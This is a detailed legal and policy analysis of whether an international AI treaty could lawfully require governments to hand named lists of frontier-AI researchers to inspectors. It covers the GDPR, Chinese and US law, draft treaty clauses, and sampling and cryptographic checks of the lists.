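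Governments are also trying to protect these transfers through legislation. During talks on changing the GDPR, several delegations raised the exchange of tax data with countries outside the EU (Council of the EU, 2026). The position member governments agreed in October includes a recital stating that transfers under the public-interest derogation may be repetitive where the public interest requires it, with tax data as an example. The recital would strengthen the case for using the derogation for a quarterly AI declaration, but it is not yet law and would not change the derogation's wording.

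### Why Article 96 would not help

Belgium also relied on Article 96 of the GDPR, which keeps certain older agreements involving transfers abroad in force until the parties amend, replace or revoke them. A member state must have concluded the agreement before 24 May 2016, the day the GDPR entered into force, and the agreement must have complied with EU law as it stood before that date.

The Belgian regulator held that Article 96 did not protect the 2014 agreement. The Market Court has asked who must prove that an old agreement complied with the earlier law, and whether governments must at least try to renegotiate one that falls short of the GDPR. It has also questioned whether a transitional rule can last indefinitely.

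A new AI agreement would fail the first condition because it would be too recent. France might try to add the personnel list to an older treaty by protocol, but that would amend the treaty and probably end the protection, at least for the new part. It could instead claim that a vague information-sharing clause in an old treaty already covered researchers' names. That would satisfy the date condition, but the previous EU law also required a specific purpose, and nobody negotiating before 2016 had verifying lists of AI personnel in mind.

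### Athletes' whereabouts in Montreal

A recipient's host country can fix a gap in protection, as the case of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) shows. Elite athletes in a testing pool must report where they will sleep each night and name an hour each day when testers can find them. WADA keeps this information in a database in Canada, and it is far more intrusive than anything on the Paris list.

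In a 2009 opinion, Europe's data protection regulators questioned whether Canadian law adequately protected the World Anti-Doping Agency's (WADA's) database. They also doubted that athletes' consent was valid, because athletes faced serious consequences if they refused. The European Commission's adequacy decision on Canada covers only recipients subject to the country's federal privacy act for private organisations, which applies mainly to commercial activities. WADA is a non-profit foundation with its headquarters in Quebec, and the Commission had no separate adequacy decision for that province.

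Canada solved the problem in June 2015 by amending the act in a budget law, without a treaty or a new regulator. The amendment extended the act to organisations named in a new schedule. The schedule listed WADA and covered the personal information it handles in its international and interprovincial activities. In 2024 the Commission confirmed that recipients subject to the act still provide adequate protection, as the EDPS notes.

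This remedy would be harder for an AI inspectorate to use. WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law, so Canada could place it under a domestic statute. An intergovernmental inspectorate would expect immunity from such a statute, though it could agree to follow its host's privacy rules, with its own supervisor overseeing compliance.

Legal protection also did not keep the data safe. In 2016 hackers broke into WADA's database and published athletes' medical records, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The amended act allowed Canada's privacy commissioner to investigate, and WADA agreed to improve its security, but that would be little comfort to a researcher whose name had already reached a foreign intelligence service.

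### The Paris list, item by item

The table applies these precedents to the 500 names, on the assumption that the GDPR and the Charter cover the ministry's transfer. France might dispute that assumption on national-security grounds.

| Requirement | How the Paris list would probably fare |
|---|---|
| Precise fields | Name, birth date and start date pass. "Role" passes only with a closed set of job categories. |
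| No sensitive data | The four-column list passes. A full payroll file with sick leave and union dues fails. |
| A clear purpose | Passes if the treaty defines frontier AI work and limits use to checking declarations. |
| A justified group | Passes more easily for defined research jobs than for every software engineer. |
| Limited retention | Passes for current staff. Keeping everyone who has left, for years, probably fails. |
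| Control of later use | A routine payroll comparison passes. Reusing an old entry to investigate someone needs new facts and independent approval. |
| Onward disclosure | Sending names to Washington or Beijing fails without equivalent protection there. |
| Individual notice | Passes if every researcher gets a letter. |
| Independent supervision | Fails if the supervisor takes instructions from the inspectorate's director or a member government. |
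| Automated matching | A fixed comparison with human review passes. A self-learning system that revises its own criteria fails. |

The retention requirement is the hardest to apply to AI researchers instead of airline passengers. The Court saw no remaining connection between an ordinary passenger's record and the fight against terrorism once she had left Canada. But when a researcher leaves the Paris developer, inspectors become more interested in her, because she may have joined a covert project. That could justify keeping her entry for a year or two while they check where she went, but not keeping retired researchers' entries indefinitely in case one of them returned to the field.

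The first line also involves more work than it seems. Canada is not allowed to make airlines supply data they do not already collect for bookings. A developer already has names, birth dates and start dates, but it might not classify its staff by the treaty's job categories, so the French law would need to require that classification expressly.

### Would a headcount or a sample do?

Even a list with every safeguard could fail in court if names are not strictly necessary. European judges ask whether a less intrusive measure could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively, and the answer depends largely on what inspectors are trying to find out.

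A headcount is a poor substitute for a named list if inspectors want to track movement. Suppose the Paris developer sends 30 experienced researchers to a covert laboratory and hires 30 graduates. Its headcount stays at 500, but a named list would show 30 departures and 30 arrivals, and inspectors could ask where the first group had gone. Names would also show whether two companies had counted the same person.

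Random sampling is a stronger alternative, because France would not need to send the full list abroad and inspectors would learn only the names they drew. Suppose the developer has 2,000 employees in Paris, declares 500 of them, and has hidden 20 researchers among the other 1,500. If inspectors drew 300 of those 1,500 at random and established what each person did, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With a sample of 100, the chance would be about 75%.

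But if the developer had hidden just one researcher, a sample of 300 would have a 20% chance of including that person. Sampling also intrudes on accountants and salespeople who have nothing to do with frontier AI, and it depends on finding out what the people sampled really do. It is also hard to use for tracking someone from one employer to another.

The case for names is therefore weaker if the agreement mainly aims to prevent large covert projects, but stronger if it also bans research that a handful of experts could do. Large projects need many people, and repeated samples would probably expose them. Even if the agreement covers small projects, France could better justify compiling a full list at home than sending all 500 names abroad, since inspectors mostly need the entries they select or cannot match. A researcher's lawyer would add that permanent codes could show arrivals and departures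 just as well as names.

A regulator might object to a broad list as the Belgian authority objected to FATCA, on the ground that it includes people who pose no risk. France could reply that tax authorities can often select accounts by size or other warning signs, whereas inspectors cannot tell in advance whose entry will expose a false declaration. This argument is closer to the reasoning the Court accepted for airline passengers.

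### Weak evidence and a very grave harm

A personnel list may be lawful despite doubts about what it can prove, because a measure must contribute to its aim but need not achieve it alone. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court noted that human reviewers had cleared at least five out of six people flagged by automated passenger screening in 2018 and 2019, but it still considered the system appropriate. A list that catches some false declarations could meet the same standard.

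Unlike passenger screening, however, an AI list would have no record of results. Negotiators could address this by copying the Canadian agreement's joint review, which takes place after one year and focuses particularly on whether using and keeping the data is necessary and proportionate. If a year of named lists revealed nothing that headcounts and samples would have missed, the parties should stop collecting names.

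Supporters of the treaty would reply that these comparisons understate the stakes. Tax evasion costs governments money and doping spoils competitions, while an AI catastrophe could kill billions of people. Suppose naming researchers raised the chance of detecting a covert project from 60% to 65%. That gain might not justify the intrusion in a tax case, but it could be worth a great deal in preventing an AI catastrophe.

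The law allows for this argument. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court held that national security is a more important aim than fighting even serious crime and can justify more serious intrusions. But it allowed the temporary retention of everyone's communications data only if there was a serious threat that was genuine and either present or foreseeable. France would need to show the judges evidence of the danger, and some of them might find warnings about future AI systems too speculative.

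Courts also have not simply allowed more intrusion as the harm gets worse. The European Court of Human Rights upheld France's whereabouts rules for athletes in *National Federation of Sportspersons' Associations and Unions (FNASS) and Others v. France* (2018), although doping is the mildest of these harms and the data are the most intrusive. Surprise tests don't work unless testers know where to find the athlete. In Opinion 1/15, the EU Court of Justice rejected the draft agreement even though the threat was terrorism.

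The gravity of an AI catastrophe is therefore a good reason to accept names when they improve detection even a little. Sending sick-leave records, keeping entries indefinitely or letting a member government choose the supervisor would not help inspectors find a hidden researcher, so the gravity of the risk does little to justify them.

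## What would a treaty have to say?

A treaty would have to oblige governments to declare the names and also make it lawful for employers and officials to hand them over. Ratification may create the obligation without making the disclosure lawful. Under Article 27 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state cannot cite its own law to justify breaking a treaty. France has never joined that convention and the United States has never ratified it, but the rule still applies to them. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the convention as codifying customary law, which binds states whether or not they join.

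Article 27 does not help the employer. Suppose France ratifies an agreement that leaves the details to national law, and its parliament still hasn't passed a reporting law when the first list is due in June. France is in breach, and if the breach is serious enough, the other parties may together suspend the agreement under Article 60. But the Paris developer still has no legal basis for disclosing its 500 names, and a personnel manager who sent them anyway could be breaking the GDPR.

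The convention's one exception, in Article 46, does not cover privacy statutes. It lets a state treat its consent to a treaty as invalid only if that consent plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who can conclude treaties.

### Turning a treaty into domestic law

The European Union might have to join the agreement alongside France. Only the EU may conclude international agreements that could affect its common rules, which include the GDPR, but its member states remain responsible for national security. The agreement would therefore probably be "mixed", meaning that the EU and its member states all ratify it, so the text would have to allow organisations as well as states to become parties.

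Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council authorises the negotiation and signing of an agreement. For a subject such as data protection, it also needs the European Parliament's consent before it can conclude the agreement. Agreements that relate exclusively to foreign and security policy don't need that consent, but one that regulates companies' payroll data would be unlikely to qualify. An agreement the EU has concluded binds its member states and ranks above the GDPR but below the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is why the Court could reject the Canadian passenger data agreement in Opinion 1/15.

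If France joined alone, it would have to meet the GDPR's requirements, whereas the EU could adjust them by treaty. Recital 102 of the GDPR preserves the EU's own agreements on data transfers. It also lets member states conclude such agreements, but only if these do not affect EU law and include appropriate protection for people's rights.

However, the EU route could be very slow. By September 2025, most of the EU's trade agreement with Canada had applied provisionally for eight years because several member states had not ratified it. France's constitution requires an act of parliament to ratify a treaty that changes matters governed by statute. A ratified treaty prevails over French statutes if the other side also applies it.

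In China, any treaty that conflicts with existing laws needs ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The same committee adopted the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (PIPL, 2021), so it could approve the agreement and amend the PIPL together. This would be wise because the Chinese constitution does not settle whether treaties prevail over statutes, and the PIPL provides only that treaty conditions for exporting data "may be followed". Under Article 31 of the 2023 Foreign Relations Law, applying a treaty also must not harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. An official who wanted to hold back a list could cite that article, so the implementing rules should name the authority that approves disclosures and limit its grounds for refusal.

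American law distinguishes *self-executing* treaties, which courts can apply directly, from treaties that need an act of Congress. The distinction decided *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction was binding domestic law, and Texas executed José Medellín that August, which broke the United States' international obligation.

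A treaty on AI personnel would need an act of Congress anyway, to create penalties and open tax records. Both houses could therefore approve the agreement by ordinary majorities, instead of the usual two-thirds vote in the Senate. The same bill could compel the San Francisco developer to report, which would avoid a gap between the two steps like the one before the 1998 chemical weapons act.

Britain has a limited mechanism designed for treaties. Section 72 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 2026, allows "relevant international law" to justify using personal data for a public task, and using sensitive data where there is a substantial public interest. Only treaties on a statutory schedule count, and the schedule contains just one, a 2019 agreement with the United States on electronic evidence of serious crime. A minister can add another if Britain has ratified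 it and both houses of Parliament approve.

The existing entry covers requests that American authorities send straight to British companies, so adding an entry for an AI treaty might let a London developer answer inspectors directly. But section 72 does not extend to legal obligation, which is a separate basis for processing personal data under the GDPR, so Parliament would have to pass another law to require the developer to answer.

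### Clauses that get the names to the inspectorate

No government has published draft clauses for a named personnel list. MIRI's draft treaty comes closest, although MIRI cautions in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, that its staff are "not well-versed in international law". That draft is much more precise about chips than about people. Each state must register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its large chip clusters within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days. A treaty would have to be equally precise about names, and it could begin by closing the gap that Article 27 leaves:

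> This agreement takes effect for a state only after the state has shown the other parties the domestic laws that allow it to carry out every clause.

This would delay the first lists, but a state could not join, promise names and then discover that its employers may not supply them. The duty itself would come next:

> Every three months, each employer declares to its national authority the name, birth date, job category and start date of every person it employs in a job defined in Annex A.

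Such a clause would give European lawmakers the detail that Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires, and it would give Congress and the Chinese legislature a text to copy. Keeping Annex A up to date is the hard part. MIRI's website draft lets the head of its proposed agency change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk. That may be sensible for algorithms, but a similar power over Annex A could make a job declarable before any national law covered it. A safer rule would give parties six months to put each change into domestic law and require only headcounts for the newly listed jobs in the meantime. Developers could exploit those six months by moving people into these jobs, but the headcounts would at least show how many.

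> Each party names one national authority, which checks the lists, forwards them without removing names, and answers the inspectorate's questions within five working days.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way. A legislative document published by Indian Kanoon gives India's proposed national authority the tasks of collecting data, checking that declarations are accurate and complete, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential information. For AI lists, this arrangement would let France rely on the transfer ground for public bodies, and the Beijing developer would not have to deal with foreigners directly. Without the deadline, a national authority could use its position to stall.

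> On joining, each party approves in advance all disclosures of the fields in Annex A. The party lists the export, blocking and security-review laws that the approval covers, and names the office responsible.

This clause mainly addresses China's blocking provisions. A vague promise to grant "all necessary approvals" would let an official argue that the security assessment for important data was a separate matter, so the approval should name each law. France also has a blocking provision, a 1968 statute that bars companies from giving foreign authorities economic or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. The statute makes an exception for treaties, so a clear clause would probably satisfy it.

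### Clauses that control what happens next

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has handled secrets from most of the world's governments since 1997. Its rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, known as the Confidentiality Annex. Many of them would suit a list of researchers, but some would not:

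| Subject | Rule for chemical inspectors | Probable rule for a named list |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The minimum necessary, specified as precisely as possible | The same |
| Incidental information | Inspectors make no record of anything unrelated to compliance | The same, so nobody notes down a researcher's sick leave |
| Staff access | Need-to-know only, with 30 days' notice to a state before anyone gets clearance for its secrets | The same, plus a log of every search for a name |
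| Declarations | All parties routinely receive them | Other parties receive totals and conclusions |
| Former staff | No disclosure after leaving, with individual secrecy agreements that last five more years | Secrecy agreements that last for life |
| Deletion | No fixed deadline | A maximum period |
| Harm from a leak | The organisation is not liable | The person named can claim compensation |

The annex mainly protects states. It classifies information as confidential if the state that supplied it asks, or if disclosure could damage that state or the convention. Under separate OPCW guidance, officials deciding how sensitive information is also consider possible damage to "any national of a State Party". But the annex gives individuals no right to see an entry, correct it or complain. Its disputes commission hears cases between a state and the organisation.

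The routine sharing of declarations is the rule that drafters should be most careful not to copy. If they did, every new party to the agreement would receive the names of the Paris researchers. A stricter clause could read:

> The inspectorate uses names only to check declarations. It does not give names to any government's intelligence, police, immigration or tax services, or tell them whether a person is listed.

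The last part is necessary because an intelligence service could otherwise send inspectors a "tip" about a researcher and learn from the reply whether she was on the list. Intelligence services could still pass information to inspectors.

A later MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would be hard to reconcile with such a ban. It drops the monitoring of researchers' "whereabouts" and keeps only that of their employment status, which removes the most intrusive part of the earlier version. But it also has the United States and China conduct the interviews and provide the embedded auditors, while a joint technical body coordinates. Each country's officials would then learn the names of the other's researchers first-hand, and China's blocking provisions would be more likely to apply.

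Scher and colleagues suggest protecting privacy with the "third party rule" from intelligence sharing, under which a recipient needs the originating agency's permission before passing information on. This would stop a government from trading names, but it protects the agency rather than the researcher. They note that the rule can even keep information from oversight bodies. A treaty that adopted it would therefore have to exempt the inspectorate's data protection supervisor.

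> The inspectorate deletes an entry two years after the person leaves listed work, unless an open inquiry concerns that person. The duty to keep names confidential continues after a party withdraws and after the agreement ends.

A deletion deadline would help in China as well as in Europe, since Article 19 of the PIPL generally limits storage to the shortest time the purpose requires. The second sentence addresses confidentiality after a government leaves the treaty. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty normally releases its parties from further performance, so a government that had learned names through a formal dispute might leave and claim that its duty of confidentiality had ended too.

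> The inspectorate follows the data rules in Annex B. An independent supervisor may examine its files and order it to correct, lock or delete an entry, or to pay compensation.

Annex B would contain the safeguards that the EDPB expects. It would also help Chinese exporters, because Article 38 of the PIPL requires them to take steps to ensure that a foreign recipient meets Chinese standards. The EDPB recommends two details that negotiators could easily overlook: a deadline for reporting data breaches, and a list, kept up to date, of the laws that let authorities in the receiving country obtain the data. For the inspectorate, that list should cover at least the laws of its host country. The power to lock an entry would let the supervisor stop inspectors from using disputed data while preserving it as evidence during an inquiry.

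> National authorities may not search the inspectorate's premises or seize its files. Immunity does not protect a staff member who deliberately leaks a name, or excuse the inspectorate from paying compensation.

The OPCW's director-general may waive a staff member's immunity after a serious breach, but need not. A director worried about the organisation's reputation might prefer a quiet dismissal, so the AI supervisor should decide whether to waive immunity instead. Each party would also have to make leaking a crime under its own law, or a leaker who lost immunity still could not be prosecuted. Even then, a government is unlikely to prosecute an inspector who leaked names on its orders. The other parties could respond by barring that state's nationals from posts with access to names, which is crude but would at least stop the next leak from the same source.

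### Secret work and personal danger

A national-security exception is probably unavoidable, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows the danger of leaving it to domestic law. As Scher notes, states have no right to refuse that convention's short-notice challenge inspections, although no state has ever requested one. Yet the 1998 American implementing act lets the president turn down an inspection that may threaten national security. A president who did so would be obeying American law and breaking the treaty. A negotiated exception could be narrower:

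> A party may withhold a name if disclosure would seriously harm its national security. It must report how many names it has withheld, keep that number within a fixed limit, and show by other means that those people are not doing banned work.

The limit on exemptions should be a small fixed number, not a percentage of staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so an allowance of 2% would exempt 100 people. They also quote David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. A hundred well-chosen exemptions could cover most of them. A limit of 20 names per party would be safer, although a handful of people could still do valuable algorithmic research.

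Other proof could include an interview with an inspector the host state has cleared, or records of the computing power available to the person's project. The parties would also need someone to settle disputes about refusals. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host state's consent, could approve search warrants. The same judge could read the withheld names in private and decide whether the refusal was justified. Governments might find this easier to accept than showing the names to 20 inspectors, but a state that distrusted every candidate could still block the appointment.

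The people on the list need a clause of their own:

> No party may punish anyone for being listed or for correcting an entry, or use a list to control where people travel or work. If a name leaks, the inspectorate must warn the person within 24 hours, and the state where they live must offer them protection.

MIRI's website draft already gives whistleblowers much of this. It makes unauthorised disclosure of their identity a treaty violation and offers them and their families asylum. Ordinary researchers, who may face similar danger after a leak, get only the general promise of privacy. Extending the disclosure rule to everyone on the list would be simple. The ban on controlling travel would be much harder to enforce, because a government can deny a researcher a passport and cite some other reason.

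The treaty could also offer researchers a benefit. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. The centre tried to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work by paying for their research. A similar fund for AI researchers whose work the treaty bans would give them a reason to keep their list entries accurate, which penalties alone would not.

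### When the Security Council demanded names

The UN Security Council once demanded a list of this kind. Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, gave inspectors the right to the names of everyone "currently and formerly associated" with Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes. The resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), also let inspectors interview people without Iraqi officials present and take those people and their families abroad for the interviews. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent.

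Iraq responded quickly but gave too few names. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, asked for the names on 12 December and received more than 500 of them 16 days later, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2002). UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reported that Blix suggested in January that Iraq could still provide an accurate list. He told the Council that Iraq had supplied some 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, whereas inspectors in the 1990s had known of more than 3,500.

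Blix could see the gap only because earlier inspectors had spent years collecting names from interviews and documents. A new AI inspectorate would start without such a record, so it would depend much more on payrolls and published papers. The Iraqi list also shows how easily people can misread an omission. Leaving out names was a failure to cooperate, but it did not prove that Iraq had the stockpiles of banned weapons its accusers expected, and American investigators found none after the invasion of March 2003.

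The Security Council could hardly impose similar terms on the leading AI powers, because China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution. A Chapter VII resolution would be more useful against a state outside the agreement, because it can bind a country without its consent, which a treaty cannot do.

Even a Chapter VII resolution would not exempt a list from review by European courts. In 2001 a Security Council committee named Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets as the Council required. Kadi had no chance to see or answer the evidence. In *Kadi and Al Barakaat* (2008), the EU Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The Court said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN resolution,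 and that no international agreement could override the EU's basic guarantees of rights. It confirmed that approach in a second *Kadi* judgment in 2013.

If the Council ordered every country to declare its AI researchers and the EU adopted a regulation to comply, the Court could review that regulation in the same way. It might annul the regulation while France remained bound by the resolution. But the Court objected to Kadi's lack of a fair hearing, not to the existence of a list. A personnel list also wouldn't freeze anyone's bank account. It would be much more likely to survive review than the sanctions list was if people were notified that they were on it and could correct errors, and if an independent supervisor oversaw it.

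### What could governments do without ratification?

A political commitment could start quickly, but it would not open most of the legal gateways. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so even a "memorandum" can be a treaty if the parties intend to be bound. If they do not, Article 27 does not apply, and a government can cite its privacy law as a reason for not keeping its commitment.

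Governments would have to fall back on weaker permissions. China could approve disclosures by administrative decision, as it did for the audit inspectors, and American developers could volunteer their lists. In France, the CNIL would have to authorise an arrangement for sending names abroad, and Britain could not use section 72.

Governments could do the most useful early work without real names. They could agree on job categories, exchange headcounts where their security rules allow, and test the matching procedure on invented payrolls. If French and Chinese officials sorted the same 500 fictional employees into different categories, the negotiators would know to revise Annex A before any parliament voted on it.

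A halfway option is provisional application under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, in which states carry out all or part of a signed treaty before they ratify it. The duties are binding while they last, but a state can end them by announcing that it will not join, unless the parties agree otherwise. Iran provisionally applied its Additional Protocol with the IAEA from January 2016, as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, and gave inspectors wider access. It stopped doing so in February 2021, after its parliament passed a law requiring this.

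Five years of access would matter a lot in AI, because automation may make lists of researchers less useful while governments are still ratifying. An incomplete list now could be more useful than a complete one once researchers no longer matter to AI development. The parties could provisionally apply the clauses on headcounts and job categories from the day they signed, and let each state add names as soon as its own law allowed.

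## Can inspectors check a list without taking the names away?

Inspectors can check much of a list without taking the names away, but data protection law usually still applies, and these checks do not help them find people missing from the list. They could read records on site, let a national authority do the matching, open a random sample of a sealed list, or compare two lists in encrypted form. In Europe, the main legal benefit of these methods is that they are less intrusive, so a judge would more readily accept an inspectorate that learns 60 names from a list of 500 than one that learns them all.

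### Reading the payroll on site

View-only access is the simplest method, and the PCAOB's agreement with China already uses it for personal data in audit files. In Paris, the developer would open its payroll on a computer with no network connection. An inspector would compare it with the declared list and leave both behind. At a minute per entry, checking 500 researchers would take a little over eight hours. Checking 30,000 researchers across a country would take 500 hours, so inspectors there would have to check only a sample.

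European law treats reading the list as a transfer, whereas the Chinese regulator's answers suggest that an export happens only when information leaves the country. Taking notes therefore has different effects in the two places. In Paris, the only change is that the treaty's safeguards, including the deletion deadline and the right to correct mistakes, also cover the inspector's notebook. In Beijing, an official might insist on reading the notebook before it left the country and so learn which researchers the inspectors doubted. In San Francisco, notes change little for the developer, but if a federal escort kept a copy and filed it by researcher, the copy would probably fall under the Privacy Act.

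The agreement could require inspectors to leave their notes and a copy of the payroll in a safe on the premises, with one key for each side. They would take home a count of mismatches and a *hash* of the payroll file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. When they returned in September, they could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had edited the June copy, which they would need to see who had left since June.

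Keeping the list in a safe does not stop inspectors from remembering what they read. Few people could memorise 500 entries in a day, but an inspector secretly working for an intelligence service might want only the 20 most senior names. View-only access is therefore much better at preventing bulk copying than targeted spying.

It also doesn't reveal forgery. Inspectors see only the payroll the developer chooses to open, so they would miss a second payroll for a covert team. Reading the social-insurance file as well would help, unless the state had altered that too.

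### Leaving the matching to a national authority

Inspectors could see even less if the French social-insurance body compared the list with its own file and reported only that 493 of the 500 entries matched. This would not involve a transfer or export of personal data as long as the result identified nobody. In China, a similar report could still count as important data if it revealed the size of a sensitive workforce.

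A statistic can identify someone if it covers a small enough group. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three tests for anonymous data: no record may be unique to one person, nobody may be able to link the data to other information about a person, and nobody may be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person. A result of "493 of 500" would probably pass, but "one of the two people hired in May did not match" would not, because a colleague could work out who that was. The authority should therefore report one total for each developer and avoid breaking it down into small groups.

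The weakness is that France would be checking its own declaration. A dishonest authority could report 500 matches whatever it found, or dismiss the seven failures as clerical errors. The inspectorate could slip 20 invented names into the batch to see whether the authority reported them as unmatched. That would catch carelessness but not collusion, because officials working with the developer would know which names were real.

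Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Under standard safeguards agreements, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them partly by taking its own measurements. An AI inspectorate could likewise watch one in every ten searches, chosen on the day. It would also need the seven unmatched names to investigate them. Sending those names would be a transfer, but a much smaller one than sending the whole list.

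### Sealing the list and opening a sample

A *cryptographic commitment* lets the developer fix the contents of its list without showing them. The developer adds a long random number to each entry, computes a hash of the two together, and gives the inspectorate the 500 resulting codes, keeping the entries and the random numbers to itself. Without the random number, the inspectorate can learn nothing about a researcher from the code. The developer cannot later substitute another name, because it has no practical way to find a second entry that produces the same code.

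Inspectors then open a random sample. To stop either side from controlling the selection, each commits to a secret number before revealing it, and the two numbers together determine which 60 entries to open. The developer hands over those entries, along with the random number used to encode each one. Inspectors recompute the codes, then look for the 60 people in the payroll.

Suppose 25 of the 500 entries are false. The developer might have listed retired employees to keep its headcount steady after moving real researchers to a covert project. The chance that the first entry drawn is genuine is 475/500. If it is, the chance for the second is 474/499, and so on. Multiplying all 60 fractions gives about 0.04, so the sample would miss every false entry about 4% of the time. Smaller deceptions are much harder to catch:

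| False entries among 500 | Chance that 60 draws include at least one | 120 draws | 225 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 45% |
| 5 | 47% | 75% | 95% |
| 25 | 96% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Repeated sampling improves the odds of finding false entries. If the same five false entries stayed on the list, four quarterly samples of 60 would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. But inspectors would also have seen about 200 different names by the end of the year and about 390 after three years. If they kept copies, sampling would mostly delay the disclosure of the list, so they should read the opened entries on site without copying them.

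These percentages apply only to entries on the list. If the developer left out 30 researchers, even opening all 500 codes would not reveal them. Sampling the whole payroll could find omitted employees, but not people on another organisation's payroll.

A sealed list is still useful when a whistleblower names a colleague left off it. Inspectors can ask the developer to open that person's entry, and the developer can't add one to the June list after hearing about the complaint. This works only if the developer has kept the random numbers for the unopened entries, which also matters legally.

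### Are the unopened codes personal data?

When the developer or ministry sends the inspectorate the 60 opened entries, it transfers personal data. The legal status of the other 440 codes depends largely on *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises.

The case followed the failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the EDPS agreed. A lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision, but in September 2025 the Court of Justice set that ruling aside and sent the case back.

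Two of the judgment's findings matter for a coded list. First, pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. Second, the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original controller knows when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The judgment concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR uses identical definitions, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

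Under the second finding, sending codes would not excuse the Paris developer from disclosing the inspectorate as a recipient. The first finding, though seemingly more helpful, may not help an inspectorate with strong powers. In its draft, the EDPB treats a legal right to obtain identifying information as a means the recipient is reasonably likely to use. If the treaty lets inspectors open any entry, all 500 codes are probably personal data in their hands, even if they open only 60.

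The developer could destroy the random numbers for the other 440 entries after the draw. Nobody could then connect those codes to names, so they would probably be anonymous. But inspectors could no longer use the sealed list to check a whistleblower's claim later.

Permanent codes would let inspectors follow researchers from one quarter to the next, but they may also count as identifying those researchers. The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently, and it counts a reference code as a possible identifier. An inspector who asks why researcher 317 has disappeared has arguably singled that person out, even without knowing the name. New codes each quarter would avoid this, but inspectors could not use them to follow anyone between quarters.

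A ban on re-identifying people would help only if it were effective. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. It lists foreign intelligence agencies among the parties that may need to be considered. In one of its examples, coded data are anonymous for a public authority but not for hackers who could steal both the data and the information needed to decode them. Coded data would likewise not be anonymous for a spy agency that broke into both the inspectorate and the Paris developer.

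The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so it could still change.

### Would the Digital Omnibus change the answer?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them.

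That last part would have helped an inspectorate that shared coded lists with its member governments. The inspectorate could have argued that the codes were not personal data in its own hands, even if an American agency could decode them.

A Council draft of 20 February 2026 dropped the Commission's new definition of personal data, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The position member governments agreed on in October also keeps the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. White adds that the EDPB and the EDPS had opposed the Commission's version, and that the EDPS warned it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

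The governments want a separate article on pseudonymisation instead. Under Article 29a of the June version, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), good pseudonymisation can make people unidentifiable to a recipient. But if the recipient passes the data to someone who may be able to identify those people, both the sharing and the later use count as using personal data. So the inspectorate could not avoid the GDPR's definition of personal data by sending codes to a government with the means to decode them.

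The same draft leaves the controller's duties under the GDPR's transfer chapter unchanged, so it is risky for France to assume that a coded list needs no transfer ground, even if the inspectorate cannot decode it. *EDPS v SRB* did not settle the point, because it concerned the duty to inform people. The safest course is to treat sending the coded list as a transfer and use the coding as one of the safeguards.

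The Council of the EU also wants the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to issue an opinion on which techniques make pseudonymisation effective, whereas the Commission wanted the power to set the criteria itself. None of this is law yet. EU leaders called for agreement before the end of 2026.

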